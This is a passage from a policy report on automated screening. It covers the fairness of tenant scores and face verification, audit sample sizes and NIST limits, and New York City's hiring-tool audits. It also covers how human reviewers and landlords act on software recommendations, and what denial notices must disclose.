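| Of those, would miss rent | 45 (5%) | 35 (5%) |
| Reliable payers whom the score would reject | 80 of 935 (8.6%) | 240 of 905 (26.5%) |

The company can say that its recommendations are equally accurate, because a recommendation to reject carries a 20% risk of missed rent in both groups. Renters in group B can reply that a reliable payer in their group is three times as likely to be rejected as one in the other group. Both statements are true. Missed rent is more common in group B (9.5% against 6.5%), and when groups differ in this way, an imperfect score whose recommendations carry the same risk in each group will generally reject reliable payers at different rates.

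Rejecting a reliable payer is like rejecting a genuine applicant in face verification, and the score in the table makes this error at unequal rates. A landlord is more likely to ask how many of the rejected applicants would have missed rent, and that share is the same in both groups. If only 10% of the rejected applicants in group B would have missed rent, the score would be overstating that group's risk, and the company couldn't defend it on that ground either. Even a score that means the same for both groups isn't necessarily justified. A different score might predict missed rent just as well and reject fewer people from group B, which matters in a disparate impact case.

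### What a public test would need

NIST publishes error rates by group for named face verification algorithms, but no public body appears to run an equivalent test of tenant screening products. Graetz and colleagues contrast renting with mortgage lending, where the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975 requires lenders to report details of each loan, including the borrower's race. Researchers have used that data to find disparities between groups, but the private rental market has no similar requirement.

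A study of health records shows how researchers could test matching accuracy across racial groups. *Evaluation of the Accuracy of Probabilistic Record Linkage Across Sociodemographic Categories* (Barboi, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) compared an algorithm's decisions with human judgments on 62,000 pairs of Indiana patient records. Two people reviewed each pair, and a third settled disagreements. Between 85% and 98% of the pairs the algorithm matched were correct, depending on the racial group and the data source. Much of the variation seems to come from the source, since accuracy was lower in newborn screening records than in the main health network for Black, white and Asian patients. Race was also missing from about 62% of the network's records. Tenant screening would be harder to test because court files don't record race, so researchers would have to recruit renters who report their own.

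Cheng, Drayton and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing*, examined both the scores and the decisions that followed from the Allegheny Housing Assessment, a tool for deciding who gets housing help in the Pittsburgh area. They found that scores were similarly distributed across racial groups and that decisions became more closely aligned with the scores, but they found no evidence that racial gaps in who received services shrank. A test of tenant screening would therefore have to follow landlords' decisions as well as the scores.

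The main obstacle to testing a particular product for unequal errors is that researchers don't know how rejected applicants would have behaved. Landlords who sometimes accept tenants against the recommendation could supply that evidence. Researchers would need about 200 such tenants in each group to distinguish a 20% rate of missed rent from a 10% rate with the usual statistical confidence. But landlords may accept only the applicants who impressed them in some other way, so a better design would pick applicants at random from just below the cutoff and guarantee their rent for a year. At $1,800 a month, the guarantee would cost about $1.7 million even if a fifth of the 400 tenants paid nothing all year. That is a lot for an advocacy group, but a large screening company or a federal agency could afford it.

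## What can audits find, and does anyone have to act on them?

An audit tests an automated system against a standard, which the auditor should choose before seeing any results. An auditor who waits can usually find some measure on which the product looks fair. For example, the same four error rates can show an eightfold gap or a twofold one, depending on which of NIST's summary measures the auditor uses.

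If a benefits agency wants to know whether its identity check works as well for people with dark skin as for everyone else, the auditor first has to choose which error to measure. The false rejection rate of the whole product suits this question better than the false non-match rate of the face algorithm, because an applicant loses the benefit whichever step fails. The auditor has to test at the agency's own threshold, since the gaps change with the threshold, and define the groups, including combinations such as older women with dark skin. The agency's logs mix genuine applicants with impostors, so the auditor needs volunteers whose identity has been confirmed in another way. Finally, the agency has to commit to a consequence, such as suspending the product if any group's rate exceeds a stated limit, because otherwise it can ignore a bad result.

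### How many people an audit needs

Even a perfectly fair product will produce slightly different error rates in two groups by chance. Auditors usually accept a 5% risk of reporting a gap that doesn't exist (5% significance) and a 20% risk of missing one that does (80% power). Under those conventions, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] ÷ (p − q)²

where p and q are the two groups' error rates. To tell a 10% false rejection rate from a 15% rate, the auditor needs 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.1275) ÷ 0.0025, or about 680 people in each group.

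| Error rate in one group | Error rate in the other | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 200 |
| 10% | 15% | 680 |
| 10% | 12.5% | 2,500 |
| 1% | 3% | 770 |
| 1% | 1.25% | 28,000 |
| 0.2% | 0.6% | 3,900 |
| 0.2% | 0.25% | 141,000 |

Small audits tend to miss unequal error rates. With 200 people in each group, an auditor would miss a gap between error rates of 10% and 15% about two times in three, and could truthfully report no statistically significant difference. Even GSA's study of complete identity products had fewer than 680 people in its darkest skin-tone group.

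False matches are so rare that an audit may find none even when the software does make them. Software that falsely matches 1 in 10,000 comparisons on average would still get through 30,000 independent comparisons without an error about 5% of the time. Zero errors in 30,000 comparisons therefore only supports a rate below about 1 in 10,000, with 95% confidence. Testers call this the rule of three, because the limit is three divided by the number of comparisons. It appears in *Biometrics Requirements* (2025), the FIDO Alliance's rules for certifying face and fingerprint checks on consumer devices. FIDO, an industry body, requires only 80% confidence, as Marshalkin (2026) notes in *Position*, a paper on age estimation software. About 16,000 comparisons without an error would be enough to support the same limit at that confidence level.

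The comparisons also have to be independent. An auditor could get 30,135 pairs of strangers from just 246 people by comparing everyone with everyone else, but each person would then appear in 245 pairs, and one person who resembles many others could cause several errors. Getting that many fully independent pairs would take about 60,000 people. Testers usually reuse people and widen the margin of error to allow for the overlap.

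Public benchmarks can be much too small to measure low false match rates. Marshalkin points out that Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard academic test set, has 3,000 impostor pairs. At a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, we would expect 0.3 errors on it. A vendor with a perfect score has therefore shown only that its rate is probably below 1 in 1,000.

### What NIST's guidelines require

Sources disagree about what share of genuine people NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* allow a face comparison to reject. Marshalkin says the guidelines recommend a limit of 5%. The volume on identity proofing, by Temoshok and colleagues, requires a limit of 1%, along with a false match limit of 1 in 10,000. The 5% figure may come from the companion volume on logging in, where users the software rejects can often use a passcode instead. For a million genuine applicants, a 1% limit allows 10,000 rejections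 and a 5% limit allows 50,000.

The guidelines' 25% limit on how much worse any group may fare is relative, so a product that rejects 0.1% of people overall and 0.2% of people with dark skin fails. One that rejects 1% of everybody passes, although it turns away five times as many people with dark skin. An auditor would also struggle to enforce the limit near the permitted maximum, because telling 1% from 1.25% would take about 28,000 people in each group.

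Providers must consider sex, age and skin tone where these affect performance. They don't have to consider race, place of birth or combinations of groups, and NIST's tests find the largest gaps in those combinations. If 1% of the women in a test had a false match rate 20 times everyone else's, the rate for women as a whole would be only 19% higher than the rate for men, and the product could pass.

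The 25% limit applies only to the face comparison. Providers must have independent laboratories test the liveness check across demographic groups, but the guidelines don't cap the share of live people it may reject. The guidelines recommend but don't require independent testing of the document check, and they don't call for results by group. The Department of Homeland Security found the worst performance at the document check and the clearest age gap in active liveness checks, so the rules on unequal errors are weakest for the steps that seem to need them most.

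The testing duties are otherwise fairly demanding. Besides the periodic independent tests, a provider must assess its face software under conditions close to real use, including on the devices applicants are likely to have. All the biometric tests must follow ISO/IEC 19795-1, on performance testing in general, and ISO/IEC 19795-10, published in 2024, on measuring differences in performance between demographic groups. These standards govern how testers measure and report, but NIST set the 25% pass mark itself. Providers must publish the results, although a summary is enough if it covers the required error rates and the groups tested. That wording seems to let a provider omit the number of people in each group, and without those numbers a reader can't tell whether a product is fair or the test was too small to show a difference.

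According to Temoshok and colleagues, the guidelines apply to employees, contractors and private individuals who deal with government information systems. They therefore bind federal agencies and, through those agencies, the companies that run their identity checks. A bank or a delivery app can ignore the guidelines unless it adopts them or signs a contract that requires them.

The biometric requirements include no penalty for missing a limit, even for federal suppliers. NIST writes the rules but doesn't inspect the products. Private certifiers do some inspections, and Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision* reports that the Kantara Initiative published criteria in March 2026 for assessing providers against the identity proofing volume. A vendor that fails presumably gets no certificate and may lose government customers, but this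 incentive depends on agencies insisting on certified suppliers.

A limit in a written standard can also fall behind the technology. NIST released the current revision of its standard in July 2025, after almost four years of work and nearly 6,000 public comments. The previous major revision dates from 2017. The best algorithms in NIST's tests already reject fewer than 0.2% of genuine pairs, so the standard's 1% limit gives a vendor that uses one of them little reason to improve.

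### Did public testing improve the software?

NIST's public tests put pressure on vendors by naming them. Its demographics page, last updated in March 2025, lists each algorithm with its submission date and ranks it on several ratios, including the false match rate for East Africans against that for Eastern Europeans, for women against men, and for people over 65 against those aged 20 to 35. A buyer can look up a vendor in minutes without commissioning a test.

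Vendors have clearly noticed unequal error rates, since Idemia and Paravision have both advertised how evenly their algorithms treat different groups. Standards have also tightened. Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises, assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance* describes a draft that cut the permitted false match rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, partly because the technology had improved.

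It is harder to show that the tests caused the improvement, because neural networks and training data got better over the same years and developers would have wanted fewer errors anyway. The best evidence of an effect is that leading algorithms barely differ on the ordinary false non-match rate, which most people use to rank them, but differ widely on the worst group's false match rate. We would expect that pattern if vendors improve whatever buyers look at. A better test would compare how quickly the gaps shrank before and after 2022, when NIST began to summarise them, but nobody appears to have done this.

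Vendors submit algorithms voluntarily, so a company can stay out of the table by not submitting any. A vendor could also submit its most accurate algorithm and sell a faster or cheaper one. Customers may also be running old versions, at thresholds quite different from the one in NIST's test. Temoshok and colleagues deal with part of this problem by requiring identity services to have a policy for telling client agencies when they change their biometric algorithms. An agency could also ask its vendor to prove which version is running, then look up that version in the table.

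### New York City's compulsory hiring audits

Tenant screening has no public test like NIST's and no comparable federal standard. The nearest evidence on what mandatory audits achieve comes from hiring software in New York City. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required employers there to have certain automated hiring and promotion tools independently audited every year, publish a summary of the results, and tell candidates that they use the tools.

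The audit centres on an impact ratio, the share of one group that the tool selects divided by the share it selects of the most selected group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, so the impact ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 doesn't adopt that rule or any other pass mark, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.4 and go on using the tool, although ordinary discrimination law still applies.

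Few employers have published audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright and colleagues, 155 students searched 391 employers' websites about five months after the law took effect and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that a crowd-sourced tracker listed 25 companies with audits by September 2024, two of which had since taken their reports down. By that November, Gerchick and colleagues had found audits from 31 organisations, covering about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies. An industry report found that more than 98% of those companies use applicant tracking software, though not all such software falls under the law.

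These counts don't show how many employers broke the law, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a human judgment. Two employers could buy the same software and only one would need an audit, depending on how each describes its hiring process. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance" because an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law, is exempt, or doesn't use such a tool.

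Employers also have a reason to decide that they are exempt. Wright and colleagues calculate that fines, at $1,500 a day, could reach at most $547,500 a year, while a discrimination case could cost much more. Publishing a poor impact ratio gives future plaintiffs evidence that an employer can avoid creating by not commissioning an audit. If a law requires publication without protecting or rewarding employers that comply, those with the worst results have the most to gain from not publishing.

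### What the published audits left out

Gerchick and colleagues collected 116 audits from 44 reports, and 83% of the audits were missing the race or sex of some applicants. Even a modest amount of missing data can change the result. Suppose a tool selects 100 of 200 white applicants and 45 of 100 Black applicants, for an impact ratio of 0.9, and another 50 applicants didn't state their race. If all 50 were Black, the ratio would be 0.6 if the tool rejected them all and 1.27 if it selected them all.

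Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the impact ratios in the published audits could have been below 0.8 in the worst case, where every applicant whose group was unknown belonged to whichever group the ratio was for. They acknowledge this is unlikely. If those applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure was 28%.

Some audits used data with little connection to real hiring. The law allows auditors to use test data if an employer has too little of its own, and 16% of the reports did so. In one case, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function, so the audit could not show how the tool treats people. Auditors may also pool records from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer can publish an audit that contains few or none of its own decisions.

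Two findings that appear to disagree can both be true because each audit contains many impact ratios. In the 13 distinct reports that Wright and colleagues collected, 96% of the ratios were above 0.8, while Gerchick and colleagues found that 53% of audits had at least one ratio below it. If an audit has 18 ratios and each has an independent 4% chance of being below 0.8, there is a 52% chance that at least one will be. A law with a pass mark would have to specify whether it applies to the share of ratios above 0.8 or to any single ratio below it, and how to treat small groups whose ratios vary widely by chance.

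### Who checks the audits?

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of its work up to June that year. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller called the enforcement system "ineffective". Auditors called the city's 311 hotline with test complaints about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

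DCWP reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. When the comptroller's staff examined the same companies, they found at least 17 potential violations. Nobody has established that the companies broke the law, but the difference is too large to be explained by close calls. DCWP's review also couldn't catch employers that had published nothing, because all 32 companies had already published an audit.

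In its reply, DCWP said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and cited limited resources. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells these audits, report that the agency fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations. But it declined to look for violations that no one had complained about, or to investigate why complaints were so rare. In September 2024 it had told Columbia News Service that it had received no complaints.

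The lack of complaints is weak evidence that employers comply. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* invites people to report an employer that used a tool without the required audit, but a rejected candidate usually doesn't know whether software was involved. An employer that skips the audit may well skip the notice to candidates too. Wright and colleagues thought the law gave DCWP no power to investigate without a complaint, but the comptroller concluded that DCWP could act on its own initiative and rarely did.

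Enforcement may now become stricter. DCWP's new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the FTC. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division at DCWP, with algorithmic decisions among the early priorities. In a speech that autumn, Levine emphasised enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. More investigations would probably produce more and better audits, but employers still wouldn't have to act on a low impact ratio unless the city changed the law.

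### Could an auditor test a tenant screening score?

An impact ratio is useful for tenant screening because an auditor can calculate it without knowing who would have paid the rent. But it can't show whether a gap is justified, and the obstacles in New York would be larger in housing. Many employers already ask applicants about race and sex for federal reporting. Landlords generally don't, so nearly every applicant's race and sex would be recorded as unknown. An auditor could infer race from names and addresses, but with the same risk of error as in the studies of eviction records.

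Wright and colleagues note that employers and their auditors typically lack direct access to the vendor's model and training data. Landlords who buy scores from screening companies typically lack this access too.

Landlords also set their own cut-offs, so a single audit of a score can't cover all its uses. In New York, auditors of scoring tools report the share of each group that scores above the sample median, whatever cut-off the employer uses. Suppose groups A and B have equal numbers of applicants, with average tenant scores of 700 and 660 and a standard deviation of 100 in each group.

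| Landlord's minimum score | Group A accepted | Group B accepted | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 580 | 88% | 79% | 0.89 |
| 620 | 79% | 66% | 0.83 |
| 680 (the sample median) | 58% | 42% | 0.73 |
| 700 | 50% | 34% | 0.69 |
| 760 | 27% | 16% | 0.58 |

A New York-style audit would report 0.73. That figure would make a landlord with a minimum of 620 look worse than it is, and one with a minimum of 760 look much better than it is. Auditing each landlord separately would fix this, but a landlord with 50 applicants a year will never reach the sample sizes in the first table.

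It would make more sense to put the duty on the screening company, which sees applicants to many landlords and, according to the industry, applies each client's criteria. It could report acceptance rates at the cut-offs landlords most often choose. New York put the duty on employers partly because a city has little power over software companies based elsewhere, but federal law already regulates screening companies. Some outside scrutiny is possible even without a new law. When SafeRent settled a lawsuit brought by voucher holders, it agreed to outside validation of any new score for voucher holders.

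The matching of records to people is much easier to audit than the score, because auditors can check each match against the court file. If 2% of renters in one group and 5% in another had a stranger's record on their reports, checking the reports of about 590 renters from each group would usually reveal the difference.

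## Do human reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

Operators often rely on a person to check the software's decisions. In experiments, people who check face matches catch many false ones but also make new mistakes, and landlords who read screening reports often treat a dismissed eviction case much like one the tenant lost.

Reviewers can correct only the cases they see. NIST's guidelines recommend a trained referee for applicants the software rejects, but a referee who sees only rejections will never notice an impostor the software accepted. Staff at a passport desk may also look at the matches, and then it matters whether they can tell a false match from a real one.

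### Why good software's errors fool people

In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) tested whether 801 untrained volunteers could spot false matches made by face recognition software. They ran four commercial algorithms on passport-style photographs of about 2,100 people and picked out the pairs of strangers that each algorithm scored as most alike at three levels of strictness. Each volunteer saw 12 pairs chosen with one algorithm, nine of strangers and three of the same person, and rated how sure they were that the two faces matched. The volunteers had no time limit and did not see the software's answer.

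The table gives the share of false matches that volunteers accepted. The figures for single algorithms and the overall figure in the middle row were converted to percentages from the paper's statistical measures.

| Software's false match rate | Algorithm A | Algorithm B | Algorithm C | Algorithm D | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 6% | 7% | 11% | 10% | 8.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10% | 11% | 11% | 10% | 10% |
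| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000,000 | 16% | 24% | 29% | 17% | 21% |

Volunteers caught most of the false matches in every row, but they missed more than twice as many at the strictest setting as at the loosest. (Edakoth and colleagues also write that detection fell by more than half, but their figures show a drop from 91.5% to 79%.) The four algorithms were about equally accurate, yet at the strictest setting volunteers missed nearly twice as many of C's false matches as of A's. That comparison rests on three pairs of faces per algorithm, so another set of lookalikes could easily change the ranking. The increase in misses in the bottom row is better supported, because it appears with all four algorithms.

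The likely reason is that a strict threshold removes the easy cases. A weak algorithm sometimes matches two people whom anyone could tell apart, but a good one at a strict threshold wrongly matches mostly people who look alike, and those pairs are hard for the reviewer too. In the bottom row, volunteers found the faces harder to tell apart than pairs that human experts had helped to select for a standard test.

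People and software don't judge likeness quite alike, however. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, found only a moderate correlation (about 0.5) between human and software ratings of pairs of photos showing the same person. They also mention software matching faces that appear to be of different sexes, which a reviewer should spot at once. If algorithms differ in how obvious their errors are, a buyer who plans to use human reviewers should test the software and reviewers together.

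None of this justifies loosening the threshold, because a looser threshold lets more false matches past the reviewer. In a million comparisons between strangers, software with a false match rate of 1 in 1,000 produces 1,000 false matches. At the rates in the table, the reviewer would miss about 90 of them. At a false match rate of 1 in 100,000, the software produces only 10, and the reviewer would miss two or three.

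Volunteers also rejected a third of the genuine pairs, if "not sure" counts as a rejection. These were the genuine pairs that the software had scored as least alike, and the volunteers may have been suspicious because they saw three times as many mismatched pairs as genuine ones. But a rejected applicant who asks for a human check is also likely to have a photograph that is hard to match. By Uber's own account, its human reviewers failed one of Pa Edrissa Manjang's selfies, while the software passed him all 36 times.

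### When the reviewer can see the software's answer

Reviewers often see the software's answer before they decide. To measure how this affects their decisions, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, gave volunteers 12 pairs of faces on paper, labelled "same person" or "different people". Each pair carried one label for half of these volunteers and the other for the rest, so the labels had nothing to do with the truth. When a pair showed two different people, volunteers accepted them as the same person 25% of the time if the label read "same person" and 17% if it read "different people". A group without labels did so 19% of the time.

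The labels changed how alike two faces had to look before people said "same", but did not make people worse at telling faces apart. Labels attributed to another person had the same effect as labels attributed to a computer, although volunteers were more likely to say they distrusted other people. A second employee who can see the first one's verdict is therefore not an independent check.

Software that is more accurate than the average person improves that person's judgments, but the two together may still do worse than the software alone. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025), 129 people judged 78 pairs of faces, saw the answers of a simulated system that was right 92.3% of the time, and then judged again. Their accuracy rose from 65.3% to 78.9%. The system alone made 6 mistakes in the 78 pairs, and the average person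 using it made about 16, because people sometimes overruled it when it was right and followed it when it was wrong. People who had been guessing switched to the system's wrong answer a third of the time, compared with 7% for people who had been certain.

The faces stayed on screen for 2, 5 or 10 seconds. People changed their answers more often when they had less time, but they did not clearly accept more of the system's errors. With only two system errors at each speed, the experiment could easily have missed a difference. Fysh and Bindemann (2017), in *Effects of time pressure and time passage on face-matching accuracy*, found that unaided accuracy fell when people had less than four seconds per pair, and that people answered "match" more often as the session went on.

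Impostors are also rare in real work, and people may stop expecting them. Mueller and colleagues cite an experiment in which people missed nearly half of the mismatched pairs when 10% of pairs were mismatched, but a quarter when half were. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, found no clear effect of rarity on accuracy, but the two conditions in which mismatched pairs were rarer contained only four and two of them.

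Showing the software's similarity score as well as its verdict might warn the reviewer about borderline cases. Mueller and colleagues found that people who saw a score leaned less towards "match" than people who saw only a verdict. The software was never wrong on the faces they used, so they couldn't test whether the score helps people catch errors. Kokje and colleagues included wrong answers and found that the score didn't help people catch them. It did make people slightly more accurate when the software was right, probably because they followed it more.

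Operators can do better than having a person approve what is on the screen. Hua and colleagues cite research in which statistically combining independent human and software judgments outperformed either alone. It also helps to choose reviewers carefully. Mueller and colleagues note that passport officers, notaries and cashiers have often done no better than untrained people, whereas specialist facial examiners reliably do better. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* identified a skilled minority who outperformed the software when they had its help. Operators could find such people with a short test, rather than by job title.

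### Reviewers and unfamiliar faces

People are generally worse at matching faces from racial groups they have less experience with, which psychologists call the other-race effect. Human reviewers can therefore add their own unequal errors to the software's.

Human reviewers and the software may even struggle with the same faces. Kokje and colleagues ran FaceNet, an openly available algorithm, on 100 pairs of white faces and 100 pairs of Arab faces. It made 14 mistakes, 11 of them on the Arab faces. Nearly all of the people who then reviewed its answers were white. If they also found the Arab faces harder, they were least able to catch mistakes where the software made most of them.

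People also rely more on the software when the comparison is harder. Barragan, Howard and colleagues found in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (2022) that the software's displayed answer swayed people more when masks covered part of the face. An unfamiliar kind of face might have the same effect, but that is an inference from masks. In the 2020 experiment, labels influenced volunteers of different races to a similar degree. Edakoth and colleagues recruited a racially mixed group but did not compare reviewers' performance on faces from their own and other groups. How much human review widens or narrows the gaps between groups is still unknown.

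### What landlords do with a screening report

A person reviewing a face match can compare both photographs, but a landlord has only the screening report, and its layout affects the decision. *Which Information Matters?* (So, 2022) tested 209 self-described landlords recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each judged 25 invented, unnamed applicants with fair credit, and could accept, reject, or accept with an extra deposit.

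Each landlord in So's study received one of three report designs. The first showed only a flag that a criminal or eviction record existed. The second showed a low, medium or high risk score, with the details behind a link. The third showed all the details but no score. A medium score meant a record such as a dismissed or settled eviction case, a filing without an outcome, an arrest or a misdemeanour. A high score meant an eviction judgment, a felony conviction or an entry on the sex offender register.

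The acceptance rates below follow from So's published odds ratios, and include applicants whom the landlord asked for an extra deposit.

| Applicant's record | Flag only | Score, details behind a link | Full details, no score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 95% | 95% |
| Medium risk | 74% | 62% | 72% |
| High risk | 73% | 39% | 60% |

Landlords who saw only a flag couldn't tell a medium record from a high one, so they treated them alike. Showing full details made no measurable difference for applicants in the middle row, even though some of them had won or settled their cases. Adding a score lowered acceptance in that row to 62%, even though the exonerating details were one click away. The score cut the odds of acceptance by a further 65% for medium scores and 86% for high ones, according to So. Odds are acceptances divided by rejections, so these percentages look larger than the change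 in the acceptance rate. The score also widened the gap in extra deposits between applicants with and without records by about 0.35 to 0.4 months' rent.

According to So, landlords show automation bias, the habit of following an automated judgment over other valid information. The experiment supports this only in part, because the reports with scores also hid the details behind a link. Some landlords may have trusted the score, and others may not have clicked. The effect of a medium score was also clearer for criminal records than for eviction records, where the difference between a medium score and a bare flag could be due to chance.

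The landlords' written explanations suggest another reason why details didn't help. About half of those who explained their approach had a blanket policy on evictions, whereas 60% considered details of criminal records, such as the charge or the date. One landlord would reject anyone with an eviction on record, and wrote that "it doesn't matter how long ago or how the case was disposed". A landlord with that policy will not be swayed by a dismissal, however clearly the report shows it.

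Most participants were small landlords, with 87% managing fewer than 10 units, and no real rent was at stake. They also had to spend at least a minute on each report, which may be longer than a busy leasing office would spend.

### How often landlords simply follow the recommendation

In early 2024, TechEquity and So surveyed 407 landlords in California. Thirty-seven percent said they followed scores and recommendations, and 60% said they reviewed them individually against the applicant's other characteristics. People may overstate how carefully they work, so the true share who follow them is probably higher than 37%.

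The 60% is less reassuring than it sounds, because many landlords who "review" a recommendation seem to be applying a fixed rule of their own. When TechEquity asked landlords what they did if an applicant failed their eviction criteria, 58% said they denied the application automatically and only 22% said they looked at the case individually. Also, 38% received only a score or a recommendation, without the records behind it, so they could not have spotted a wrong record.

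TechEquity also reports that small landlords and those charging the lowest rents relied more on recommendations. The differences are small (roughly 40% against 37% overall) and could be due to chance in a sample of this size.

### What the reviewer needs

Anna Miller's report lists Amy Miller's eviction judgment and a filing that Anna's landlord withdrew. A landlord who sees only a score of 5 can't check either entry. A landlord who sees the entries might notice the wrong first name, but would have to read the court file or ask Anna to learn about the withdrawal, because the report omits it.

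Screening companies decide how much of an applicant's record a reviewer can see. So's study of 25 sample reports from 20 companies found that most listed records without a score, but some had no field for the type of case. One gave a dollar amount without showing whether the landlord had claimed it or a judge had ordered it. Access can also differ within one landlord's business, as in a Connecticut lawsuit where staff at the building saw only a flag.

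The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights (2026), a US coalition, recommends that landlords invite applicants to explain eviction filings and criminal records when they apply, since few have the time or money to appeal after a denial. This gives the reviewer information that the report can't contain. But applicants can only explain records they know the report will include, and Anna has never heard of Amy Miller's case.

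Employees also need permission to disagree with the recommendation. If a leasing agent overrides a "decline" and the tenant stops paying, the mistake is visible, but an agent who follows it and turns away a good tenant will never find out. Following the recommendation is therefore safer for the agent unless the employer explicitly allows overrides. Recording each override and the reason for it would show whether staff ever disagree, and whether they do so more often for some groups. It would also identify the tenants who moved in despite a bad score, whose payment records are needed to test the score.

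### Would free discretion be fairer?

One argument for scores is that landlords are biased too. A score applies the same formula to everybody and an auditor can test it, whereas a landlord's hunch leaves no record. According to So, landlords who reject someone often say they chose a better-qualified applicant, which can hide discrimination. Upturn objects that scores strip out context and push landlords towards rigid rules. Both complaints can be true, since rigid rules and unexplained preferences exclude people in different ways.

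Evidence that compares the two is scarce. So's experiment removed applicants' names to keep out racial bias, so it can't show how landlords would use their discretion if they could guess an applicant's race. TechEquity surveyed renters and landlords separately, so it can't link a landlord's method to the applicants that method excluded. In the housing aid programme near Pittsburgh, decisions moved closer to the scores, but there is no evidence that racial gaps shrank.

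Another remedy is to limit the information landlords can use, but this could backfire if landlords without records guess at an applicant's reliability from a name or an accent. Since June 2020, Minneapolis landlords may not use credit scores, evictions more than three years old or certain old convictions to screen applicants. McKay and Leo's *Unintended consequences of limiting rental screening* treats the policy as a natural experiment, and its title indicates that the effect was not simply wider access. *We Go Totally Subjective* (2020), a study of landlords in Seattle, examines why discrimination law has difficulty regulating how landlords choose tenants when housing is scarce.

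Some decisions don't need discretion. If a landlord or a legislature decides that dismissed eviction cases should not count, software can remove them before anyone sees the report. In So's experiment, showing landlords that a case had been dismissed didn't stop them from counting it.

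## Do denial notices tell people what went wrong?

A rental applicant whose screening report wrongly includes someone else's eviction can't explain the error to a landlord until she knows about it. US law relies on the adverse action notice to prompt her to check the report. The landlord must tell her that a report counted against her and which company supplied it, but doesn't have to tell her which record led to the decision. Many private landlords appear to send no notice, and people who fail an identity check often have no clear right to one.

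### What a landlord has to disclose

The duty to give notice covers worse terms as well as denials. Under FTC guidance for landlords, these include requiring a co-signer, a larger deposit or a higher rent than other applicants would pay. A landlord who doubles the deposit because of a bankruptcy on a credit report must give notice.

Under the FCRA's notice provision in the U.S. Code, a denial notice must give the decision and the screening company's contact details. It must also state that the company did not make the decision and can't give the specific reasons for it. Finally, it must tell applicants that they have the right to a free copy of the report within 60 days and the right to dispute anything inaccurate or incomplete. The landlord can give the notice orally.

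A landlord who used a credit score has to disclose it in writing or electronically, along with its source, date and range and the main factors that lowered it. This is the closest the law comes to requiring a reason for a denial, but it does not cover other risk scores (Wu, Nelson and Kuehnhoff 2023, *Digital Denials*). A notice could therefore explain an applicant's credit score in detail and leave out the tenant score that led to the denial.

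Denial notices must say that the screening company can't give reasons for the decision, even when its own software applied the landlord's criteria and returned a "decline". The landlord may know even less. Consumer Finance Monitor reports the CFPB's concern that automated scores can leave landlords unable to explain a denial well enough for the applicant to challenge it. A housing advocate in Oregon told Wu and colleagues that landlords often say they don't have the reason and send the applicant to the screening company. The company can then point to the statement in the notice that it can't give reasons.

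### What a lender would have to add

Lenders have a stricter duty under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which prohibits discrimination in lending. A lender that rejects an application must give its specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The regulation that implements the act rules out answers such as "you did not reach our qualifying score".

Renters don't benefit, because the only federal appeals court to consider the question decided that a residential lease is not credit. Wu and colleagues want the CFPB to treat leases as credit only for these notices. Some renters do have a right to reasons, because HUD's rules require subsidised housing providers to include them when they reject someone. According to TechEquity's *Screened Out of Housing Update* (2025), HUD also recommended in 2024 that landlords in general send letters explaining denials, but the recommendation isn't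 binding.

A denial notice would help Anna only if it listed every entry that lowered her score, and ideally how many points each one took off. Removing the eviction judgment alone would leave her far below the 70 she needs. Correcting three of the five wrong entries is enough only if two of them are the judgment and the misdemeanour. If she corrected the judgment and two of the eviction filings, she would reach 65 and be rejected again.

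Landlords have some reason to keep parts of their criteria private, since an applicant who knows the exact income cut-off can forge a pay stub to match it. But Anna can't alter a court record, so telling her which records counted carries little risk of forgery.

### How many renters get a notice?

In 2022 the CFPB concluded that many landlords do not consistently tell applicants about their right to dispute a report or give them the information they need to do so. It based this on complaints and focus groups, which can't show how often landlords skip notices. The CFPB's *Federal housing agencies strongly encourage landlords to provide tenants written notice* adds that some renters learned of a denial only when they contacted the landlord themselves.

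The best figures come from an April 2023 survey by the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group. It received 253 responses from lawyers, advocates and counsellors in 35 states and Washington, D.C., though fewer answered each question. The table gives the share of respondents who chose each answer.

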